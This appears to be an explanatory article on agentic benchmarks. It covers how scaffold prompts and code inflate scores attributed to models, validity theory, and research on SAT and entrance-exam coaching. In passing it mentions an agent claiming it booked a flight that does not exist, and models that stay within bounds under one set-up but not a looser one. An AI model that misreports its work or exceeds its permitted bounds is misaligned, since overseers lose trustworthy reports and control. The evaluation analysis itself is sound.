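# Telling model capability apart from strategy supplied by the scaffold in agentic benchmarks

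## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks for testing how well an AI system carries out work that takes many steps, such as repairing a program, resolving an insurance denial across several websites or computing a risk score from a patient's records. The system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. The model can only write out a request to open a file or press a button, so the people who run the benchmark add software that supplies it with information, carries out its requests and feeds back the results. This software, together with its prompts and rules, is the scaffold (many engineers call it a "harness"). The model and the scaffold together make up an agent.

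An agent's benchmark score is usually the share of tasks it completed, and results tables tend to list it beside the model's name. But the scaffold's prompts may include advice on how to approach the tasks, and with good advice an agent may pass tasks it would otherwise have failed. Measuring what the model can work out for itself therefore requires separating its contribution from that of the people who wrote the advice.

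Simpler tests leave less room for the scaffold to affect the score. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions. It needs only a short template with a request for an answer, a question and four options, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently. Evaluators word the template differently, but the model still reads one prompt and gives one answer, whereas an agent may read and act a hundred times before it finishes.

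### One run, step by step

SWE-bench Verified makes a convenient example. It consists of 500 tasks, each taken from a real fault report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the page on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs describes the procedure in unusual detail. (Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed, which matters for its scores but not for seeing how a run works.)

At the start of a run, the evaluator's software loads a task, starts a container (a sealed-off working area that behaves like a separate computer), and puts the project's code inside. Epoch AI deletes the project's later history from this copy and cuts off the network so that the model can't look up the fix that human programmers eventually made.

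Next, the scaffold assembles the prompt, the text the model will read. Epoch AI's prompt includes the fault report, some information about the code, the available tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It also includes a warning not to alter the project's tests.

The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The action is only a proposal, and *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes what the model proposes from what the scaffold executes. A proposal's effect depends partly on the scaffold's design. For example, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran SWE-bench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it built an editing tool that replaced a passage of code only if that passage occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model got an error message and could try again.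 A different tool might have replaced the first match, or all of them, and the same proposal would have had a different effect.

The scaffold adds the output of each action to the history, which the model reads before it acts again. As the history grows long, some scaffolds keep all of it, while others drop old output or have a model summarize it, which can lose details the agent needs later.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit. Epoch AI allows two million tokens of reading and writing, plus a separate, larger allowance for text the system has already stored. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its code as it stands.

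The last component is the scorer, the procedure that turns a finished run into a mark. For SWE-bench Verified, the scorer runs unit tests that the model does not see beforehand, each a short program that checks one behaviour of the code. Other benchmarks use a person or a second language model as the scorer. An agent's own account of its success is poor evidence. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

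### What the scaffold controls

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a scaffold as three procedures. The first builds what the model sees, the second carries out its actions, and the third decides when the run ends. In symbols, let *s* be the complete state of the run at a given step: the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as the stopping procedure *T*(*s*) gives 0, the agent repeats three operations:

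- *c* = *C*(*s*): the scaffold builds a context *c* from the state.
- *a* ~ π(· | *c*): the model produces an action *a*, with probabilities that depend on that context.
- (*o*, *s*′) ~ *U*(· | *s*, *a*): the scaffold executes the action, collects the observation *o* and updates the state to *s*′.

The model appears only in the middle line, and its input is *c*, not *s*. If *C* leaves out an error message from ten steps ago, the model cannot take it into account, however capable it is. The scorer runs outside the loop and gives the whole trajectory a score between 0 and 1.

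Three procedures are enough for a definition but rather coarse for an evaluator deciding what to inspect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six parts. The right-hand column below illustrates how each part could alter a bug-fixing run.

| Part | What it covers | How a change could alter the run |
|---|---|---|
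| Observation | Turning raw output into something the model can read | Cutting test output to its last few lines may remove the line that names the fault |
| Context | The instructions, tool descriptions and history in each prompt | Added advice gives the model an approach it did not have to find |
| Control loop | The order of steps, retries, delegation and stopping | An automatic second attempt rescues a run after a careless slip |
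| Actions | The tools and the way the model calls them | A strict editing tool blocks some wrong edits |
| Stored state | Notes, plans, files and checkpoints that last between steps | A saved plan keeps unfinished work in front of the model |
| Checks | Tests, permissions, budgets and rollback | Running the tests before every submission does the model's checking for it |

The scaffold helps the model through both code and prompts. The prompts need to be divided further because they can help in quite different ways.

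Interface help is the information a test-taker needs to take the test at all: the format for actions, the tools, and how to submit. Leaving it out causes failures that have little to do with ability. Anthropic's guide mentions a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without naming the file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can do the work properly and still fail. Telling the agent the path is interface help. Epoch AI's warning about the tests is also interface help, because a model that renamed a function during a sensible repair could fail tests that still use the old name.

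Strategy text is the advice in a prompt on how to approach the task, such as hints, checklists, workflows and worked examples. A lessons section is the part of the prompt that holds advice drawn from earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks, whether a person or a model wrote it. A typical entry would be "Faults in this project usually start in the rounding code." Developers also call such a section a playbook or a memory.

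Strategy text is not always where an evaluator would look for it. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lita* that tool descriptions often contain instructions that amount to a workflow. Such text is hard to remove entirely. Even their own scaffold, designed to be as light as possible, has a task template with a slot for validation steps, which describe how the agent could check its solution.

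### One bug, two prompts

In an invented task, a user reports that a small program for splitting restaurant bills divides $10 among three people into shares of $3.33, losing a cent. The scorer has two hidden tests. One checks that the shares of a $10 bill add up to $10, and the other checks the same thing for a $10 refund, which the program treats as a negative bill. The refund test catches a tempting but incomplete repair that hands out leftover cents only while the leftover is greater than zero. With a refund, the leftover is minus one cent, so the program hands out nothing and the cent is still missing.

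With a bare prompt, the model gets the user's report, the tools and an instruction to fix the fault. Suppose it runs the program, sees the missing cent and makes the tempting repair. It then tries a few odd bills, including a refund, finds the remaining error and corrects it. It passes both tests without anyone having told it to take any of these steps.

Now suppose the evaluator adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reproduce the bug, then edit the code, then test edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs tend to break. A model that goes through the same steps and passes the same tests gets the same mark, but the pass supports a narrower conclusion. It still shows that the model can write a script that triggers a fault, find the cause and choose sensible edge cases, since the added sentence didn't mention refunds. It no longer shows that the model would think to reproduce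 the bug, or realise that a repair that worked on one bill might not work on all of them, because the prompt already told it to reproduce the bug and test edge cases.

A model that passes with the longer prompt might have taken exactly the same steps with the bare prompt, so the pass doesn't show that it needed the extra instructions. A pass with the bare prompt is not perfect evidence that the model chose a good strategy either, because it may find the full repair immediately without reproducing the bug. A model that fails the refund test with the bare prompt may be unable to get refunds right, or may not have tried one. If the prompt explicitly told it to test edge cases, the second explanation is less likely.

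The longer prompt resembles prompts in current use. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve from their own past runs, includes instructions for mini-SWE-agent, a very small public scaffold. Under these instructions, the agent should reproduce or understand the issue when possible, verify the change, and test edge cases when feasible. Dai and colleagues object that even mini-SWE-agent "embeds handcrafted rules that partially encode solutions", and that fixed workflows can hide a model's weakness by limiting the mistakes it can make. Such prompts contain what any competent programmer knows, which is why they matter to an evaluator who wants to find out whether the model knows it too.

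The record of a run does not always show whether a strategy came from the model. In the example that Anthropic published from its SWE-bench runs, the model looks over the files, writes a script to reproduce the bug, runs it, changes the code, runs the script again and submits after 12 steps. Anthropic's prompt included a suggested approach, and the bug report contained steps for reproducing the problem. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the model would have written the script without them.

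### One figure, read as a fact about the model

The bill-splitting task is one case of a general problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write a score as *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*), the result that model *m* gets when it runs in scaffold *c* and scorer *j* marks the work. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models, uses one scaffold and one scorer, and readers treat the result as a property of *m*.

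Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A passes 60 of 100 bug-fixing tasks with the bare prompt and 61 with the longer one, while model B passes 40 and 60. The models look about equal on a leaderboard that uses the longer prompt, but A is far ahead on one that uses the bare prompt. Both results are correct for the agents tested. But a reader who drops *c* from the description of the first result would wrongly conclude that A and B are equally good at fixing bugs.

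A scaffold can supply strategy through its code as well as its prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a scaffold whose code retries failed requests, fetches every page of results, removes duplicate records and submits the answer, so the model does little except fill in a template. Readers who attribute the score to the model alone then credit it with decisions it didn't make.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that people treat an agent's benchmark score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a guide to deploying the agent. They consider only the last use well defined, because someone deploying an agent is interested in the model and scaffold together. Even that holds only for a buyer who will use the same scaffold, because a company that writes its own prompts is deploying a different agent.

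Epoch AI's newsletter recommends running all models in one standard scaffold when comparing them. This removes one source of unfairness, but the score still doesn't measure the model alone. A and B had the same prompt, and it closed the gap between them by giving B something that A already had. To find out how much the best current systems can do, the newsletter instead recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, whose scaffolds include many of their makers' design choices.

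The same problem affects comparisons over time, because scaffolds improve along with models. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards. A trend line through both old and new scores would have combined gains from better models with gains from the upgraded setup, without distinguishing between them.

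Evaluators also use agentic benchmarks to judge risk, such as whether a model could help somebody break into computer systems. A high score from a prompt full of expert strategy may overstate what the model offers to a person without that expertise. A low score from a bare prompt may understate what it offers to an expert, or to anyone who copies an expert's prompt. The scaffold can affect what an agent is inclined to do as well as what it can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a proposal for describing scaffolds in a standard form, notes that safety outcomes vary with the scaffold and asks evaluators to report them for the model and scaffold as a pair. A model that stays within bounds under a finished product's prompt and permissions may not do so in a researcher's looser set-up.

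## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Models A and B looked about equally good at fixing bugs with the longer prompt, but not with the bare one. Someone who wants to know which model can find its own approach needs the bare prompt, while a company that will give its agent the longer prompt should test with that one. The evaluator should therefore write down the claim the score has to support before choosing a prompt.

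AI researchers often skip this step. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they tend to report benchmark results as though these were the same thing as capabilities. People who design exams and psychological tests have worried about the difference for much longer, under the heading of validity.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

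The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to what people take a test's scores to mean. "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such," he wrote. His reason was that a score depends on the test-taker and the setting as well as on the questions. A written driving test may be good evidence that a learner knows the road signs but very poor evidence that the learner can park.

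The professional standards for educational testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Researchers who work on health questionnaires, such as Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), take the same view in *The argument-based approach to validity*.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a rival account on which validity is a feature of the test or its results, for instance because the ability being tested causes the differences in scores. The paper treats the two accounts as complementary, and for an agent benchmark both lead to much the same check. B gained 20 tasks when the prompt changed and the model stayed the same, so on either account a change in B's ability can't explain the gain.

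### Too little of the ability, or too much of something else

Test designers use the term "construct" for the ability they want to measure. Messick describes two ways a test can mismeasure it, and most tests do both to some extent.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, by Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the company Tessl (2026), gives examples. Every SWE-bench task starts from a clearly written report and a fix that the project accepted, whereas developers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between program structures. The hidden tests check local behaviour, so an agent can pass them all and still leave code that a reviewer would immediately reject. The paper cites research on 456,000 code changes that agents proposed to real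 projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, compared with headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures come from different tasks and agents, so the gap is only a rough indication of what the tests miss.

Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, where something other than the construct causes stable differences in scores. Unlike the effects of luck, these differences don't even out over many runs.

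Irrelevant difficulty can lower a score. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in such hard prose that poor readers score too low. With agents, the difficulty often comes from the connection between the model and its tools. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one scaffold may accept a command that another rejects as malformed. A provider's safety filter may also block a request before the model has produced anything, and a scorer that checks only final answers will record a failed task.

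Irrelevant easiness raises scores instead. It occurs when stray clues let some test-takers answer correctly without the ability being tested, or when a musician in a sight-reading exam is given a piece they have already practised. In software repair, the bug report may contain the solution. Gorinova and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench that found a 32.67% rate of such leakage.

The scaffold can also do the work itself, as in the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, where its code retries failed requests and removes duplicate records. That example comes from ComtradeBench, a benchmark of downloading and cleaning trade records. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The scorer also contributed to the close scores, because it checked the form of the submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct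 ones. A claim about a model's capability makes sense only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about.

Strategy text can cause both faults at once. If the construct includes deciding how to approach a repair, a checklist removes that decision from the test, which then underrepresents the construct. The checklist also adds irrelevant easiness, and in the invented example it adds far more for B than for A. If both models had gained the same number of tasks, their scores would still have been too high, but A would have kept its lead.

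Whether a checklist counts as irrelevant help depends on how the construct is defined. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious" and gives an example from mathematics testing. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had defined a broader ability, "mathematical power", that included it. Similarly, thinking to test edge cases is part of software repair for an agent that has to work alone, but it may not be for an agent that always gets a checklist from its engineers.

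Definitions of this kind are often missing or disputed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers from six leading conferences, each of which introduced a new language model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The selection started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection.

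Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers also found that 61.2% defined the ability as a composite of several others, and they mention "agentic capabilities" as an example. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

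These counts depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out everything after 2024 and benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, so it is a better guide to academic habits than to the newest agentic benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and controlling for skills the benchmark isn't meant to measure. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose creators gave their model a calculator because arithmetic slips could obscure its reasoning. Such help can make a score more valid. The same argument justifies helping agents with the interface, but it justifies giving them strategy text only if the benchmark isn't meant to measure the choice of strategy either.

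### From a score to a decision

An evaluator who knows what can go wrong still has to decide what to check first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that his field offered plenty of advice on how to collect evidence and very little on which evidence to collect. He proposed starting from the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score, writing out each inference that leads from the score to that conclusion, and gathering evidence where the reasoning looks weakest. The result is a validity argument, a chain of claims from the score to the conclusion, with evidence for each.

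Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this method to machine-learning benchmarks. The evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can be enough to defeat the argument even if the others are sound.

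Take the claim "model A is better at autonomous software repair than model B". It needs at least two inferences, and acting on it needs another:

1. From the observed score to the task domain: A would also do better than B on other faults of the same kind.
2. From the task domain to the ability: A does better because it is better at repairing software on its own. **Strategy text breaks this step.**
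3. From the ability to a decision: a team should therefore give its repair work to A.

Suppose the evaluator used the longer prompt, so that A passed 61 tasks out of 100 and B passed 60. The step to the task domain is mostly a matter of statistics. The tasks should be a fair sample of the domain, the models should not have trained on them, and there should be enough of them. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

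√(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The one-point lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 tasks the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and the evaluator could say with some confidence whether A and B really perform alike on such faults.

However, they would perform alike with the longer prompt. In the notation *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*), the statistical step estimates the expected score over all such tasks from an average over 100 of them, with the scaffold *c* held fixed. The step to a claim about ability drops *c*, which is justified only if the scaffold did none of the work that "autonomous" refers to. Here the prompt told both models how to proceed. Running more tasks with the same prompt would never reveal the lead that A has without it. The opposite error is also possible. If A were only better at following checklists, the longer prompt could put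 it ahead of a model that plans repairs just as well.

The evaluator can still defend a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order, so the scores are a better guide to how models rank than to how often they will be right elsewhere. Agent evaluators can't assume that rankings will hold. When Zhang and colleagues ran τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with each of its four built-in scaffolds, the ranking of the models changed. For A and B, the defensible conclusion is that they repair about equally many faults when the prompt supplies a procedure.

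That may be all a team needs if it plans to use the longer prompt anyway. It can go straight from the task domain to the decision and pick the cheaper model. The broken step matters to someone who wants to know about the models themselves or will use them without that prompt.

### Four claims and one checklist

"Better at software repair" can thus mean several things, four of which are common enough that an evaluator should explicitly choose between them. The right-hand column shows what happens to the instruction to reproduce the bug, edit the code and test edge cases.

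| Claim | What the evaluator wants to know | What the checklist is |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | What the model does with a task, tools and no advice on method | Contamination |
| Shared minimal interface | How models compare when all get the same basic tools and instructions | An extra that changes the comparison, even if every model gets it |
| Best prepared | The most the model can do with good preparation | One means of preparing it |
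| Whole product | How well a finished agent works as its users receive it | Part of the object under test |

The unaided claim and the shared-interface claim are easy to confuse because both require a prompt without strategy text. They differ in whether the evaluator may remove irrelevant difficulty, such as trouble with an unfamiliar tool. To find out what a model can do unaided, an evaluator may give it whichever editing tool it handles best. In a comparison under a shared interface, the evaluator gives every model the same tool and accepts that it may suit some better than others.

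If the score is meant to show what a model can do with the best preparation, leaving out the checklist could be a mistake. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. The resulting score is a lower bound, because someone may later find better preparation. B's score with the longer prompt therefore shows that it can pass at least 60 of the 100 tasks.

If a company sells an agent with the checklist built in, the checklist is as much a part of the product as the model is. An evaluator who removed it to isolate the model would be testing something no customer will use.

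### Model or system?

The choice of claim depends on what agent benchmarks should measure, and researchers disagree about that. Some want one standard scaffold, so that scores reflect the model. Others hold that a model and its scaffold form a single system, and that only the system can be scored.

Zhu and colleagues argued for a standard scaffold in an earlier version of their paper. They compared the model to a racing car's engine and said that engineers have to put two engines in the same chassis to find out which is better. They also argued against using a product such as Claude Code as the common scaffold, because its maker designed it around its own models. A competitor's score would then mainly reflect how well its model works in a scaffold built for other models.

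A standard scaffold can still supply strategy. The earlier version recommended smolagents, an existing general-purpose scaffold, as the reference, but in the later version Zhu and colleagues note that it contains worked examples and routines for planning and replanning. No single scaffold suits all models equally either, because developers may have trained a model with particular tool conventions, as Gorinova and colleagues point out.

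Gorinova and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a coding agent in practice is a composite and that a benchmark should treat it as one. Their main evidence is the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 appears in nine different scaffolds. Its success rate ranges from 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Some of that spread may come from other settings, such as how much computation the model could use for each answer, but the underlying model was the same in every entry. Comparing two leaderboard entries that differ in both model and scaffold therefore means comparing systems.

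An evaluator can still measure the model's contribution by holding the scaffold fixed and varying the model, the reverse of the comparison in the Terminal-Bench figures. Gorinova and colleagues themselves cite a study in which swapping the model inside one scaffold changed the rate of solved issues two- to threefold. They also want benchmarks to report separate results for the components of a system, which would make little sense if only the whole were measurable.

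Each side is right about some of the four claims. The shared-interface claim requires a standard scaffold that is minimal. Such a scaffold can also serve for the unaided claim if the model has no trouble using the tools. It is a poor way to find the most a model can do, since Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in another scaffold. It is also the wrong thing to test for the product claim. The system view fits the product claim exactly, and it helps with the best-prepared claim, because somebody has to look for the scaffold that suits each model. It can't show what the model would do unaided, which can only mean without strategy text because no agent runs without a scaffold.

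In their later version, Zhu and colleagues accept both model comparisons and system comparisons, but treat them as separate goals. Before reporting a score, they want evaluators to decide what they are comparing, which parts they hold fixed or vary, whether the result covers one set of conditions or several, and which other results are comparable with it. An evaluator can put most of this in one sentence before the first run. For A and B, it might be "Given a fault report, the code, basic editing tools and no advice on method, A repairs more faults in Python projects than B." Because that sentence excludes advice on method, the evaluator knows to take "test edge cases" out of the prompt.

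## What research on test coaching found

Removing advice like "test edge cases" from a prompt matters only if such advice changes scores. Educational researchers have studied the same question in people since the 1950s, under the name of coaching. The coaching effect is the difference between a person's score after preparing for a test and the score the same person would have gotten without that preparation.

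*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent estimate, combining 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies of college entrance exams, English proficiency tests and other large-scale tests. Each study compared students who had prepared with a control group that started from a similar level, though only about half of the programmes assigned students at random. Preparation raised scores by an average of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42).

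The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) and corrected for small samples. An effect of 0.26 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Effects varied widely between programmes. Hao and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.37, which is larger than the average effect. If these effects are normally distributed, roughly a quarter of the programmes had no effect on scores or lowered them.

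Some of this variation is associated with the content of the preparation. Programmes that taught test-taking skills, such as eliminating wrong answers and managing time, had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for those that did not. Programmes that used commercial workbooks averaged 0.40, and the rest averaged 0.15. Preparation focused on the test's subject (0.33) or on its exact content and format (0.32) had much larger effects than broad teaching of general skills (−0.04). Programmes that encouraged students to seek support or manage their anxiety also had larger effects, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only studies with a low risk of bias. The number of hours of preparation made no detectable difference.

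These comparisons are between studies, so programmes that taught test-taking skills may have differed from the others in other ways too. Hao and colleagues also had to count a skill as untaught whenever a study didn't mention it. Still, the result for test-taking skills is the most relevant one here, because a checklist in a prompt similarly tells a model how to go about a repair without teaching it any programming.

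### The SAT studies

Much of the older evidence concerns the SAT, an American college entrance exam. During the period studied, it had mathematics and verbal sections, each scored from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100. A 10-point effect on one section is therefore about 0.1 standard deviations.

Betsy Becker's 1990 review collected 70 estimates from 25 reports. Briggs (2005) notes in *Meta-Analysis*, a critique of that review, that the 70 estimates showed an average effect of 30 points per section, while Becker's preferred summary, which used only published studies with control groups, was much lower. Later researchers used national surveys. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) had data on more than 4,000 people who took the test in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended coaching outside school. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (Briggs, 2001)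 and *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect* (Domingue and Briggs, 2009) used government surveys that followed students through high school. Hao and colleagues also describe a 2012 review by Montgomery and Lilly that included only experiments.

| Study or review | Evidence | Mathematics (points) | Verbal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | Published studies with control groups | 16 | 9 |
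| Powers and Rock | Survey of 1995–96 test-takers | 13 to 18 | 6 to 12 |
| Briggs (2001) | Survey begun in 1988 | 15 | 6 |
| Domingue and Briggs | Survey begun in 2002 | 11 to 15 | 6 to 9 |
| Montgomery and Lilly | Ten experiments from 1970 to 2000 | 33 | 24 |

The estimates in the first four rows are similar, with coaching adding perhaps 20 to 30 points to the combined score. Domingue and Briggs found a statistically significant effect only in mathematics. Montgomery and Lilly's total of 56 points is about twice as high, but still far below the average gains of 100 to 140 points that companies such as Kaplan and The Princeton Review advertised for their courses (Briggs, 2002, *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*).

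### Why the estimates differ

The companies' figures are high partly because scores rise even without coaching. In the survey that Briggs analysed in 2001, students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and later the SAT itself. Their combined scores rose by about 60 points on average, whether or not they had prepared. A company that reports only how much its customers improved includes this rise in its results. In *Coaching for the SAT*, Powers (1993) lists the belief that such gains measure the effect of coaching as a common misconception.

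A control group accounts for the retest gain only if its members resemble the coached students, and people who buy coaching differ from those who don't. In Domingue and Briggs's sample, 40% of the coached students did more than ten hours of homework a week, compared with 25% of the uncoached students. The coached students also came from better-off families and had scored 23 points higher in mathematics and 16 points higher in verbal on the PSAT, before the coaching could have helped them. The two groups' school grades were almost the same. The coached students might well have pulled further ahead even without a course.

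Briggs's 2001 analysis shows how much such differences can matter. When he adjusted only for students' earlier scores on the same section, coaching appeared to add 33 points in total. The estimate fell to 22 when he also adjusted for family background and school achievement, and to 21 when he added motivation and other kinds of preparation.

In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission investigated commercial coaching, and its Boston office estimated that one company's coaching raised verbal scores by 55 points. The commission's consumer protection bureau then adjusted for students' backgrounds and lowered the estimate to 30. Donald Rock, a researcher at the organisation that produces the SAT, found that the same customers' verbal scores had already been rising faster than other students' before the course. After adjusting for this, he put the effect at 17 points. Briggs (2005) points out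 that Becker's review used the original 55.

Domingue and Briggs used propensity score matching as well as ordinary regression. Matching estimates each student's probability of being coached, then compares coached and uncoached students with similar probabilities. The two methods gave similar results, which is reassuring because it suggests the findings don't depend much on the choice of method. But if some kind of ambition leads students both to buy coaching and to do well, and the survey didn't record it, neither method could adjust for it, because both rely on recorded characteristics.

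Random assignment solves this problem in principle. In a 1983 analysis of published SAT studies, DerSimonian and Laird found that comparing coached students with national norms gave effects four to five times larger than matched or randomised comparisons did. But in several experiments that Briggs describes, the control students took retired SAT papers while the coached students took the official exam. The control group's scores often fell between the two sittings, perhaps because those results didn't count, which would have made coaching look better than it was. Problems like this may help explain why experiments disagree. The randomised studies in Becker's collection had median effects of 12 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal, well below Montgomery and Lilly's averages.

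The amount of coaching also varied, but how much it matters is not entirely clear. Messick and Jungeblut (1981), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, found that longer programmes produced larger gains, with steeply diminishing returns. They estimated that the first 20 hours add about 20 points in mathematics and that doubling that gain takes 120 hours. When Briggs added newer studies and dropped those without control groups, the correlation between hours and gains fell from 0.71 in both subjects to 0.41 in mathematics and 0.31 in verbal.

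### Practising on the same questions

Taking a practice test can raise later scores even without any teaching. Kulik and colleagues' 1984 synthesis of 40 studies, which Hao and colleagues summarise, found that practice raised scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations when the practice test was identical to the real one, and by 0.23 when it was an alternate form with different questions of the same kind.

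A gain on new questions could reflect a generally useful skill, such as better pacing. The extra gain on identical questions probably comes largely from remembering them, and is a poor guide to how the person would do on others. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate of this extra gain, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

Hao and colleagues found no benefit from timed practice tests in their own collection of studies. Programmes with these tests had an average effect of 0.19 and those without had 0.29, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest this is because school and university exams depend more on knowledge than the cognitive tests in earlier research did, and because students rarely get to practise on the exact questions they will face.

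### Four accounts of a higher score

A 20-point gain can mean different things depending on what caused it. Hao and colleagues use four explanations that Arendasy and colleagues set out in 2016: familiarity with the test, test-taking tricks, test-specific knowledge, and real growth in general ability.

A student whose ability has grown, for example by learning to reason better, deserves the higher score and should do better on other tests too. Test-specific knowledge is a real but narrower gain. A student who studies the algebra on the syllabus knows more algebra, so the score is still a fair guide to the material tested, but a university would be wrong to treat it as a sign of general mathematical talent.

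Familiarity with a test's format doesn't increase ability, but it can make a score more accurate. A student who wastes five minutes working out how to fill in the answer sheet gets a mark that is too low, and practice removes this source of construct-irrelevant variance. The comparison between students is unfair only if some have practised and others haven't. Test-taking tricks do the most damage to a score's validity. If a student can rule out two options because of how the examiners tend to word wrong answers, the score goes up and partly reflects knowledge of the examiners' habits.

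Hao and colleagues found some support for every account except growth in general ability. Preparation for one test had almost no effect on other tests in the same field (g = 0.06), although this figure comes from only five results in four studies. The benefit of teaching test-taking skills fits the account based on tricks. The evidence for familiarity is less clear. Students who had taken or prepared for the test before gained 0.69 from preparation, while those who had not gained 0.06. Hao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that familiarity helps, but if learning the format were the main benefit, newcomers should have gained more. The larger figure also comes from just four studies.

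In practice the accounts overlap. One course for an Israeli entrance exam taught students to sort verbal analogies into about ten types, such as "a was once b" or "a needs b to do something", and to look for the relation before choosing an answer. This is a technique for one kind of exam question, but it is also a sensible way to think about how two words are related.

### Do coached scores mislead?

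That course was part of an experiment by Allalouf and Ben Shakhar (1998), reported in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*. They tested whether coaching harms predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores forecast another result that people care about. If coaching mostly teaches tricks, coached scores should forecast that result less accurately.

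One study included 366 students at eight Israeli institutes that prepare people for university, all of whom had taken the entrance exam before. About three-quarters, chosen at random, took a 40-hour course between two sittings of the exam, and the others sat it twice without a course. Only two of the course's 24 units dealt with test-taking tricks, and the rest worked through the types of question. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, the coached group gained 24.5 points and the control group 0.7. The coaching effect was therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the effect found in other studies.

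Allalouf and Ben Shakhar then compared the exam scores with the students' averages in their school-leaving exams, which they could obtain for 274 of them. The correlation rose from 0.41 before the course to 0.47 after it in the coached group, and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the control group, which took no course. Neither increase was statistically significant, but there was no sign that coaching made the scores worse predictors. This counts against the common assumption that coaching necessarily corrupts a score.

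However, the researchers calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting a change of 0.15 in the coached group's correlation but only a 57% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Some of the school-leaving results also dated from before the course, so the scores were not always being compared with later results.

A correlation can also miss inflated scores. If a course gave every student the same 24 undeserved points, their order would stay the same and so would the correlation, but each would score higher than an equally able student who hadn't taken it. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar checked for this by comparing how coached and uncoached students with the same exam score did in their school-leaving exams, and found no significant difference.

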